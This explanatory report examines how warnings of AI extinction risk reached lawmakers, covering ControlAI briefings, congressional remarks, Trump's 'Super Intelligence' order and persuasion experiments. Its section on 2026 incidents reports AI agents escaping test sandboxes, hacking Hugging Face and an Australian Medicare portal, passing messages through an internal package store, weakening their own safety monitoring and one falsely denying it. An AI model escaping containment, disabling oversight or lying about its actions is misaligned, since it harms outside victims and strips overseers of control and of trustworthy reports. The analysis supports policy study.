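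There was also no comparison group. Every politician heard about extinction, so nobody knows how many would have signed after a talk about bioweapons or fraud. The pitch mixed the effect of saying "extinction" with the effect of showing who else had said it. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* advises showing the politician the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, and pointing out Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives. Some politicians noticed Bill Gates's name without prompting.

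The text they signed, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, mentions extinction only in its first sentence, which reports what Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives have said. It then praises specialised AI, warns that superintelligence would compromise "national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. A politician could agree with all of that and still think extinction far-fetched. Summing up the results in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea described a coalition of lawmakers who recognised superintelligence as a national security threat, which is close to the language Kyle had adopted in Munich.

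A proper test would randomly assign politicians who had already agreed to a meeting to hear either the blunt version or a milder one, then show them all the same names and the same statement. Researchers have run experiments like this on the public, but ControlAI was running a campaign and had no reason to give half its audience a pitch it thought was weaker.

The briefings do show that ControlAI could talk about extinction without being turned away. It briefed the prime minister's office, the House of Lords held two debates on the subject, and a Labour MP later introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted. The advice a campaigner might have heard by 2016, to always avoid the word "extinction", no longer held in Westminster, if it ever had.

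### Skynet in Congress

American politicians were also using language that their advisers might once have cut. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects examples in *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*. In the summer of 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, said she was "not voting for the development of skynet and the rise of the machines". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, called artificial superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Another politician used "the singularity", a term avoided in the big public statements of 2023, as a synonym for AGI.

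Campaigners chose these remarks, so the remarks can't show how common such views were among the 535 members of Congress. Some are weak even as examples. In one, the speaker says only that industry leaders have discussed superintelligence and that it could reshape American society. Several others date from before 2025.

Greene was objecting to a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the rest of her sentence is about federalism. A member can cite Skynet to oppose a bill without having a view about instrumental convergence. Other members relied on the authority of experts, as Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen had done. One cited "very, very knowledgeable people", including somebody he had spoken to that day, and another said the country must not ignore Hinton.

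Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's mistake could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Another politician said that the race to be first in AI might turn out to be a race to be the first to lose control. Vance had treated competition with China as a reason not to stop, but these members used it as a reason to worry about safety, without asking anyone to care less about China.

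### Is AGI the wrong thing to govern?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that AGI is an illusion and that the idea distorts governance by drawing officials' attention away from the particular things computers do. In his view, machines pursue the objectives people give them, and it is sensible to write separate rules for separate uses, such as medicine or copyright.

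Kokotajlo, Altman and Vance could all talk about AGI and mean different things by it, so no inspector could enforce a rule that took effect when a company "reached AGI". Legislators seem to have noticed this. The Californian and European laws use thresholds of computing power, which don't depend on the term.

His claim about objectives is less reassuring, because the models that resisted shutdown in experiments were working on tasks that people had given them. A machine can resist shutdown without general intelligence or a goal of its own.

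The distortion Mueller describes is easier to find in speeches about the race with China than in statutes. Mallaby, in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims conflict. A government that expects superintelligence within two years will settle such conflicts very differently from one that expects ordinary progress for decades. The first will waste money and accept unnecessary dangers if Mueller is right, while the second will have spent its preparation time on matters such as rules for medical software if he is wrong.

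## What did the AI incidents of 2026 do to the credibility of the warnings?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. By September, Anthropic, Google and Meta had confirmed that their models had also broken into outside systems. People who warned about AI could now cite incidents as well as arguments and test results.

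The usual complaint about tests, that researchers designed a scenario in which the model was bound to misbehave, doesn't apply to incidents. Nobody planned the break-in at Hugging Face, and the victim was a real company. But researchers can't rerun an incident with one condition changed, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the account of the company at fault.

### From a message board to a break-in

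OpenAI published its account in a technical report on 26 August. The company had been measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model used only internally. Both worked as agents, meaning that software let them take actions on a computer. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment separate from the internet and the company's other systems, and disabled certain safeguards to see the full extent of the models' abilities.

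The incident had begun in May, when agents started using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to communicate with one another. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, describes these exchanges as unauthorised message boards. In early July, agents compromised the store and caused an outage. They then exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, also using login details that other organisations had left publicly exposed.

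Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack* cites a Financial Times report that the company had received a warning that its training methods could lead to such an incident.

OpenAI called the models' actions an unintended "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. One lesson it drew was that reward hacking is common in training and testing. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had illustrated this in 2016 with a robot that switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess. OpenAI also noted that persistence is valuable in an agent but can make misalignment worse.

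This looks a lot like instrumental convergence. The agents had an ordinary goal, solving a test, and breaking out was useful for reaching it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, drew a similar conclusion in *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*, which calls the episode new evidence that a "capable, goal-directed agent will sometimes override its instructions". It also criticises OpenAI for being slow to explain when it learned of the breach.

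Some security specialists saw the more familiar problem of poor security. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, questioned why agents in a sandbox had access to a caching proxy, a server that fetches material from elsewhere and keeps copies. Poor security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried, so both explanations can be right.

### The other break-ins

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its alignment assessment, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly,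 but it found no attempt at concealment.

OpenAI's agents defeated the controls that kept them off the internet. Anthropic's models faced no such controls and were acting partly on false information, which they wrongly kept relying on despite evidence against it. News reports often treated the two companies' incidents as one story, even with this important difference.

OpenAI disclosed further cases in the autumn. In June, one of its agents had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

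On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases that bear more directly on loss of control. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

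### Did anyone lose control?

Bengio and colleagues count an incident as a loss of control only if control is extremely costly or impossible to regain. Nobody lost control of the agents by that definition, since OpenAI detected their behaviour and investigated it. OpenAI did lose control for a while by looser definitions.

At Hugging Face, the agents had the ability, the tendency and the opportunity to do harm, and they got past the safeguards. This happened outside a staged experiment, though the harm was fairly small. The incident makes it harder to argue that a dangerous ability and a tendency to misuse it would never occur in the same system. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, which would require far greater abilities and the defeat of far more people trying to stop it.

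OpenAI and Anthropic had also asked their models to hack. An agent attacking the wrong target during a hacking exercise is weak evidence of how it would behave when answering a customer's email. None of the disclosures shows that a model valued its own survival or wanted power. OpenAI added that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, although this is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical case. The cases where agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring are harder to dismiss because those agents had routine instructions.

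Incidents can reveal behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test. If an agent breaks out once in every 100,000 runs, a tester who makes 1,000 runs has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a company that makes a million runs should expect to see it ten times. But nobody can work out a rate from incidents without also counting the runs in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to Fortune. That count could come from agents that misbehave often or from very reliable agents in heavy use.

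### A resignation goes viral

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME on 8 September, covered bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. It linked the bills to growing fear that powerful systems would escape human control. ControlAI had already drafted such a bill for a Labour MP in Britain.

That evening Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, a personal newsletter, put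 the post's views at 104 million by the next day.

Coxon also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

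The two men's deadlines were easy to confuse. Coxon's decade ends in 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% over ten years would mean about 1% a year, or roughly 4% by the end of 2030. But he gave 10% as a minimum, and the risk might rise as AI improves.

A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment as "low". Hubinger's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict that, because the company was assessing models it already had and he was thinking about the next ten years. Few people who saw both assessments in the news would have known this.

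Coxon's post made two claims, one about what AI developers believe and one about what AI might do. Hubinger's reply is good evidence for the first, at least for himself and colleagues he knows well. It is weaker evidence for the second. He has seen internal results that outsiders haven't, but he offered the number as a personal opinion, and nobody outside the company can check how he reached it. Critics had dismissed Stephen Hawking as a famous man talking about someone else's subject, but Hubinger's position still made him difficult to dismiss in that way.

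Politicians from both parties responded within days. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". On the television programme The View, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department, which employs the government's AI safety researchers. The House was in recess that week, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative from Florida, asked the Speaker to call a special session on AI.

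BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report, describes these reactions. It attributes the lawmakers' calls to the two researchers' warnings and mentions the hacking incidents as background. President Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns, which put Cruz and Luna at odds with him. But both had spoken up before the following week, when he made opposition to the warnings a matter of loyalty. Their remarks are therefore better evidence that lawmakers in both parties were worried than that Republicans were willing to defy him.

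### The president's reply

On Monday 14 September, Trump wrote in a series of posts that the warnings were part of a "sick conspiracy" to sabotage America and his legacy, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Trump told an audience of thousands over speakerphone that fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over".

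Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and argued that slowing down would waste America's lead over China. He also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. Critics who suspect regulatory capture have long answered that such rules might cripple smaller competitors first.

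David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already attributed the warnings to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's post, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI.

Part of this charge has a basis in fact. Wealthy donors have funded work on AI risk for years and paid for fellows in Congress, and Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterm elections. But Sacks would need evidence that someone coordinated Coxon, Hubinger and the politicians who reacted to them, and even that would not show that the warnings were false. His theory also doesn't explain the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI described in a report that made its own security look bad.

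Trump called the idea that machines might take over a hoax, which is the part of the warning that draws most on the philosophical case. But his administration continued to accept that hostile people might misuse AI. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his June order on voluntary testing as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

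This rejection differed from the Obama administration's in 2016. Obama's officials thought superintelligence was too distant to affect policy, but they promised to watch for signs that it was getting closer and could change their view if signs appeared. Once a president has called the warning a conspiracy, officials take a political risk by looking for those signs.

### The accord and the order

On 29 September, 15 days after the posts, Trump met AI executives at the White House. The executives included Huang, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and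 board oversight.

CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* also quotes a description of the accord as "almost like a constitution". Unlike a constitution, the accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, and that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Trump had evidently decided that AI needed some safeguards beyond his own oversight, or that the public wanted to see some.

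The same day, the president signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The old terms remain in existing laws, regulations and contracts.

The order defines Super Intelligence using an existing law's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and produces predictions, advice or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. The system does not have to far exceed the best human minds, so a program that recommends films meets the definition. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also meet it, because they were pursuing an objective that OpenAI had set them.

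*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order changes the government's terminology but not the scope of federal law. The order also tells the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and changes to existing statutes. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that Kratsios had 60 days to do this, until 28 November. Six days before the order, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international bodies that could hold back innovation.

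### How the word lost its warning

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book popularized "superintelligence" as the name of a danger. In Robert Entman's terms, the word came with a problem (machines more capable than people), a cause (goals that people could not correct), a judgement (this could be catastrophic) and a remedy (solve the control problem first). Trump's order kept the word but replaced all four. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the White House as saying the new name better captures the "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology.

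The replacement was possible because both sides agreed that AI was becoming extraordinarily capable. Campaigners had spent years trying to persuade officials of this, and by 2026 anyone could see it in the products. Campaigners found it alarming, but the president saw it as something to boast about. He could accept everything they said about AI's capabilities without sharing their concerns about controlling it.

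Others still use "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. Wang's view is close to I. J. Good's 1965 argument, and Meta was one of the companies whose leaders attended the September meeting.

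The new vocabulary could make the warning harder to state inside the federal government. An official who wants to discuss an AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field now needs another term, because "Super Intelligence" already covers film recommendations. A campaigner who asks for a ban on superintelligence may sound to that official as if they want to ban computers. A bill can avoid the confusion by defining its terms, but people discussing it in meetings and headlines won't have those definitions in front of them.

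Trump tried to make the term "artificial intelligence" disreputable by calling people who still use it "the enemy", but this hasn't worked very well. Giella found that the State Department used "Super Intelligence" for one of its programmes and then "AI" four times on the same page. Six of the 12 science projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their names. The day after Trump's order, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

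Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, said on 1 December that from next year Congress would use the term only for a frontier model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". He was defending the older meaning of the word against the president's. Three days later Trump said that the technology "might be too super" sometimes and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The remark is too vague to count as a change of policy, but it seems inconsistent with calling the risk a hoax.

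### Brussels and Beijing

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly responded to the break-ins by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

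Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. The argument has some force in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the hacking. Legislators wrote many AI rules with products in mind, but a model can do damage during testing, before it is released.

China's official warnings about AI became stronger in November. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong.

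An essay in Qiushi carries political weight but is neither an official risk assessment nor a law. China also has diplomatic reasons to present itself as a responsible voice on global governance, especially while Washington opposes new international bodies. Even so, the essay counts against Trump's argument that slowing down would give China the lead, because that argument assumes China's leaders see no danger in going faster.

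### Incidents, insiders or arguments?

The table lists what officials did from September to December and the reasons they or their representatives gave. The last column uses the four levels of official credibility: discussion, acceptance in an official assessment, staff or money, and binding duties.

| Action | Main grounds | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks by Kelly, Cruz and Luna | AI's risks, after two insiders' warnings | discussion |
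| American and British bills to ban superintelligence | fear that systems will escape control | discussion, unless the bills pass |
| Accord between Trump and the companies | public confidence | none of the four, because it is voluntary |
| Super Intelligence order | the technology's promise | none of the four, though it binds agencies to a word |
| US Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas | possible breaches of consumer law | binding, but under older law |
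| Qiushi essay | signs of escape, and an intelligence explosion | discussion |
| European Commission's planned investigations | the break-ins | binding, under the AI Act |

The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The commission has power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can investigate without taking a view on whether AI might escape human control.

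Insiders seem to have been best at getting politicians' attention. OpenAI published its long technical report on 26 August, but the loudest reaction in Washington came two weeks later, after a seven-paragraph post. Incidents were more useful to regulators, who need a date, a victim and a responsible company before they can open a case. The European and American regulators did not need new laws, and the break-ins gave them a reason to use their existing powers.

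Few officials cited the philosophical argument itself. Qiushi came closest by naming the intelligence explosion. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders instead used the language of emergency, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence as a way to control an "exploding and dangerous technology".

The effects of incidents and insiders are hard to separate because Coxon resigned soon after news of the break-ins. Geoffrey Hinton drew wide attention by leaving Google in 2023, when no company had disclosed a comparable incident, so a resignation can make news without one. But the bills to ban superintelligence were already in the news on the day Coxon resigned, so his post can't have prompted them.

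## What do experiments and surveys show about which framings persuade?

Real events such as the break-ins and Coxon's resignation happen together, so their effects are hard to separate. Experimenters can randomly assign people different messages and keep everything else the same. Researchers have started doing this with AI risk, but mostly with members of the public.

### Extinction against jobs and children

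*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that made them most and least want to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across all participants.

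Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method ranks messages but does not measure how much any of them changed people's minds. A message scores zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often, so some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can lower a theme's average, as happened with mental health.

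When polls ask about one risk at a time, people are apparently about as worried about losing control of AI as about jobs, even though they are less willing to sign a petition about losing control. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It found that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues put concern about loss of control at around 60% across various polls, including this one. The lower willingness to sign is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction made readers somewhat more worried about it, because worry and willingness to act are different outcomes.

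Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers with no link to their own lives, but concede that they have no direct evidence that this applies to AI. Their results cast some doubt on the first explanation, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and both concern mass death. People may find it easier to picture a weapon than a machine with the wrong goals.

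Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement came out in May 2023 but barely changed during the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more in August 2025, when newspapers covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

Trippenbach and colleagues also want to reduce catastrophic risks. They advise campaigners to start with concerns about jobs and children, then direct public pressure towards safety testing, independent audits and liability rules. They admit that such a campaign could stall at measures like age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control.

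### Who says it, and how vividly

Supporters of AI safety have long argued about whether to rely on famous names, probabilities or stories. The experiments so far don't settle this because they change several things at once. An experimenter could test the effect of a name by printing the same passage under two different names, or the effect of a probability by giving the risk as 1% in one version and 20% in another.

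*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings: a piece by Stuart Russell, whom the experts were likely to respect; Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future; an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy, mainly about technologies other than AI; and a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Russell and Aschenbrenner make different arguments in different styles, so this design can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of vividness.

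*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment on whether humanlike descriptions of AI affect people's views. Participants gave their opinions before and after reading a packet of articles. The researchers added a "Doomsday" packet to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all. That packet differs from the others in subject as well as tone, so it can't isolate the effect of alarming language.

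*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard audience that heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. The audience's median estimate of the risk, assuming that advanced AI develops unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

But these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Their median estimate before the talk was already well above the 20% that the worried forecasters gave in the 2023 project, although the two groups answered different questions. The estimates rose least among people who already knew the subject well, perhaps because they had heard the arguments before.

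### When detail makes a story less believable

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, studied vividness in more depth, but on subjects other than AI risk. They built a program that uses AI to help people write a story about how a policy failure would affect their lives. Participants answer questions about themselves, and the program writes an opening based on their answers and suggests phrases as they continue the story.

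The team ran two experiments, one on science funding with 1,007 people and the other on satellite cybersecurity with 894. In the first, participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and another used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

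The table shows how much the personalised stories changed people's answers, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. "Closeness" is how relevant and easy to imagine the issue felt.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
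| Policy support, against the expert's story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, against unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 moves the average person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 71st, while an effect of 0.16 moves them only to about the 56th. The stories therefore made both issues feel much closer but had a large effect on policy support only for satellites.

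Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. Among participants who knew more about science funding, the stories had almost no effect on policy support.

Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that "more specificity is not always more credible". Specific details helped some participants imagine the problem but gave others something to reject. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme in comments about what worked and also in those about what didn't. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive criticisms were that the story was implausible, and one participant found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

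This conclusion comes from participants' comments, because neither experiment randomly varied the amount of detail. Complaints about plausibility were also more common in the satellite experiment, where the stories changed policy support more, so some people's doubts evidently did not stop the stories from persuading participants on average.

The finding probably carries over to AI in one respect, since the year in the title of *AI 2027* gave readers something specific to dispute, much as the 14-month wait did. The large effect on support for satellite security is less likely to carry over. Many participants realised while writing that they depended on satellites for everyday things such as card payments, and there is no similar everyday example of an AI takeover. AI is also constantly in the news and the parties have begun taking sides on it, so opinions may now be as hard to shift as those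 about science funding.

A personal story can also distract people from the policy. In the science experiment, about 13% of the criticisms came from people who had focused on their own predicament and thought less about funding. A campaigner who gets an official to imagine a disaster still has to explain how the proposed law would prevent it.

### How much of the news was about extinction?

Existential risk took up a small share of news coverage of AI harms, at least until late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and categorise the harms in each article. Of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a harm, 7.24% mentioned an existential risk. About half mentioned risks to society, such as lost jobs and political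 deception, and about a third mentioned legal and rights issues, such as privacy and discrimination.

The 7.24% that raised existential risk comes to about 1,180 articles. That is less than 3% of the full sample of 42,853 articles about AI, many of which reported no harm.

The share was higher in Europe and the Middle East (9.0% each) than in North America (6.7%). It was also higher in outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated as having a right-wing bias (9.1%) than in those it rated as having a left-wing bias (6.8%). The differences are modest, and GPT-4o often disagreed with human coders about how to categorize a harm. The researchers could also read only articles that were free online, so the sample left out newspapers with paywalls.

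The 7.24% is an average for the whole period, so it can't show whether coverage of extinction rose after ChatGPT appeared or fell after the Bletchley summit. Nerlich found a rise in the number of articles, but that doesn't settle the question because coverage of AI as a whole was growing too.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same three researchers compared 12,385 articles from six countries. This time they put extinction in a broader category that also covers unreliable AI. About 20% of the American articles fell into this category, but that is not the share about extinction. Within it, right-biased American outlets focused on AI causing mass harm or escaping control, while left-biased outlets focused on what AI does badly, such as ChatGPT's reliance on crude guardrails that users can easily break.

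So in those years, American readers were more likely to see the extinction warning in right-wing outlets. Trump later told those outlets' audience that the warning was a hoax. His posts may have changed how much the outlets covered it and in what tone, but neither study includes articles published after October 2024.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied the language people use about AI. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and interviewed 44 AI professionals, 13 of them twice. Their software places words that people use in similar ways close together. On Twitter, the five words and phrases nearest the topic the researchers labelled "existential risk" were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out".

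The major public statements of 2023 left out the word "singularity", but Twitter users had been linking it with extinction for years. The Twitter data end in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, so they can't show whether leaving the word out helped separate the two ideas.

One interviewee, a software engineer, told the researchers that when he encounters "catastrophic" or similar words, "I switch off completely". This is one person's reaction, but lack of interest can't explain it, because he worked in AI and had agreed to talk about it at length.

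Anthis and colleagues also describe how a warning can backfire. A campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate AI strictly, but listeners remember only the first part, which excites investors. Anthis and colleagues cite Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They did not measure how often this happens, but Trump's Super Intelligence order, which used the word without the warning, fits their account well.

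### What legislators respond to

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others gave expert information. A control group received only basic facts about the think tank.

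Emailing legislators a story raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, about as much as emailing them expert information. Engagement meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, or registering for or attending a webinar. Emails about ethics and social harm worked as well as those about the economy and competition with China, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond.

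The experiment is valuable because it recorded what real offices did, but it measured clicks rather than votes. The emails went to legislative offices, so an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator. The experiment did not include extinction as a theme.

A story can even reduce support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that narrative messages can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. A campaigner who only counted clicks could miss such an effect.

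Surveys of officials are scarce. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report a follow-up survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They invited 7,355 and heard from 129 in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Even if those 129 were a random sample, the margin of error would be almost nine percentage points. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than those who don't, which is a larger problem.

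*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. That study surveyed 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving vehicles and robotic surgery.

The legislators who replied to Jacobson and colleagues broadly supported action on AI across party lines, including some kinds of regulation. But their answers may be out of date, because public opinion on how to govern AI has since grown more partisan, according to work that Jacobson and colleagues cite. In a more recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, from August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77% that people could use it to stir up political chaos. Both the legislators' answers and the poll came before the break-ins of 2026.

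People can give the same answer to a survey question about regulation but want very different laws. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on how the public wants governments to regulate AI, measures how far people agree that AI "requires regulation". Someone thinking about deepfakes and someone thinking about extinction could both agree strongly but oppose the bills the other supports.

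### Why a committee may react differently

When Seismic asked people to name important problems without prompting, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Most voters are therefore unlikely to punish a politician for ignoring AI, even if they tell pollsters they are worried about it. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions, rather than voters, mostly determine policy on issues like this.

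Legislators also get their information differently from people answering online surveys, who read a message alone and respond at once. A committee member may hear the same message from an aide who has checked it, then learn that a trusted colleague thinks it is nonsense. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) examines how staff briefings, cues from others and group discussion affect the positions legislators take.

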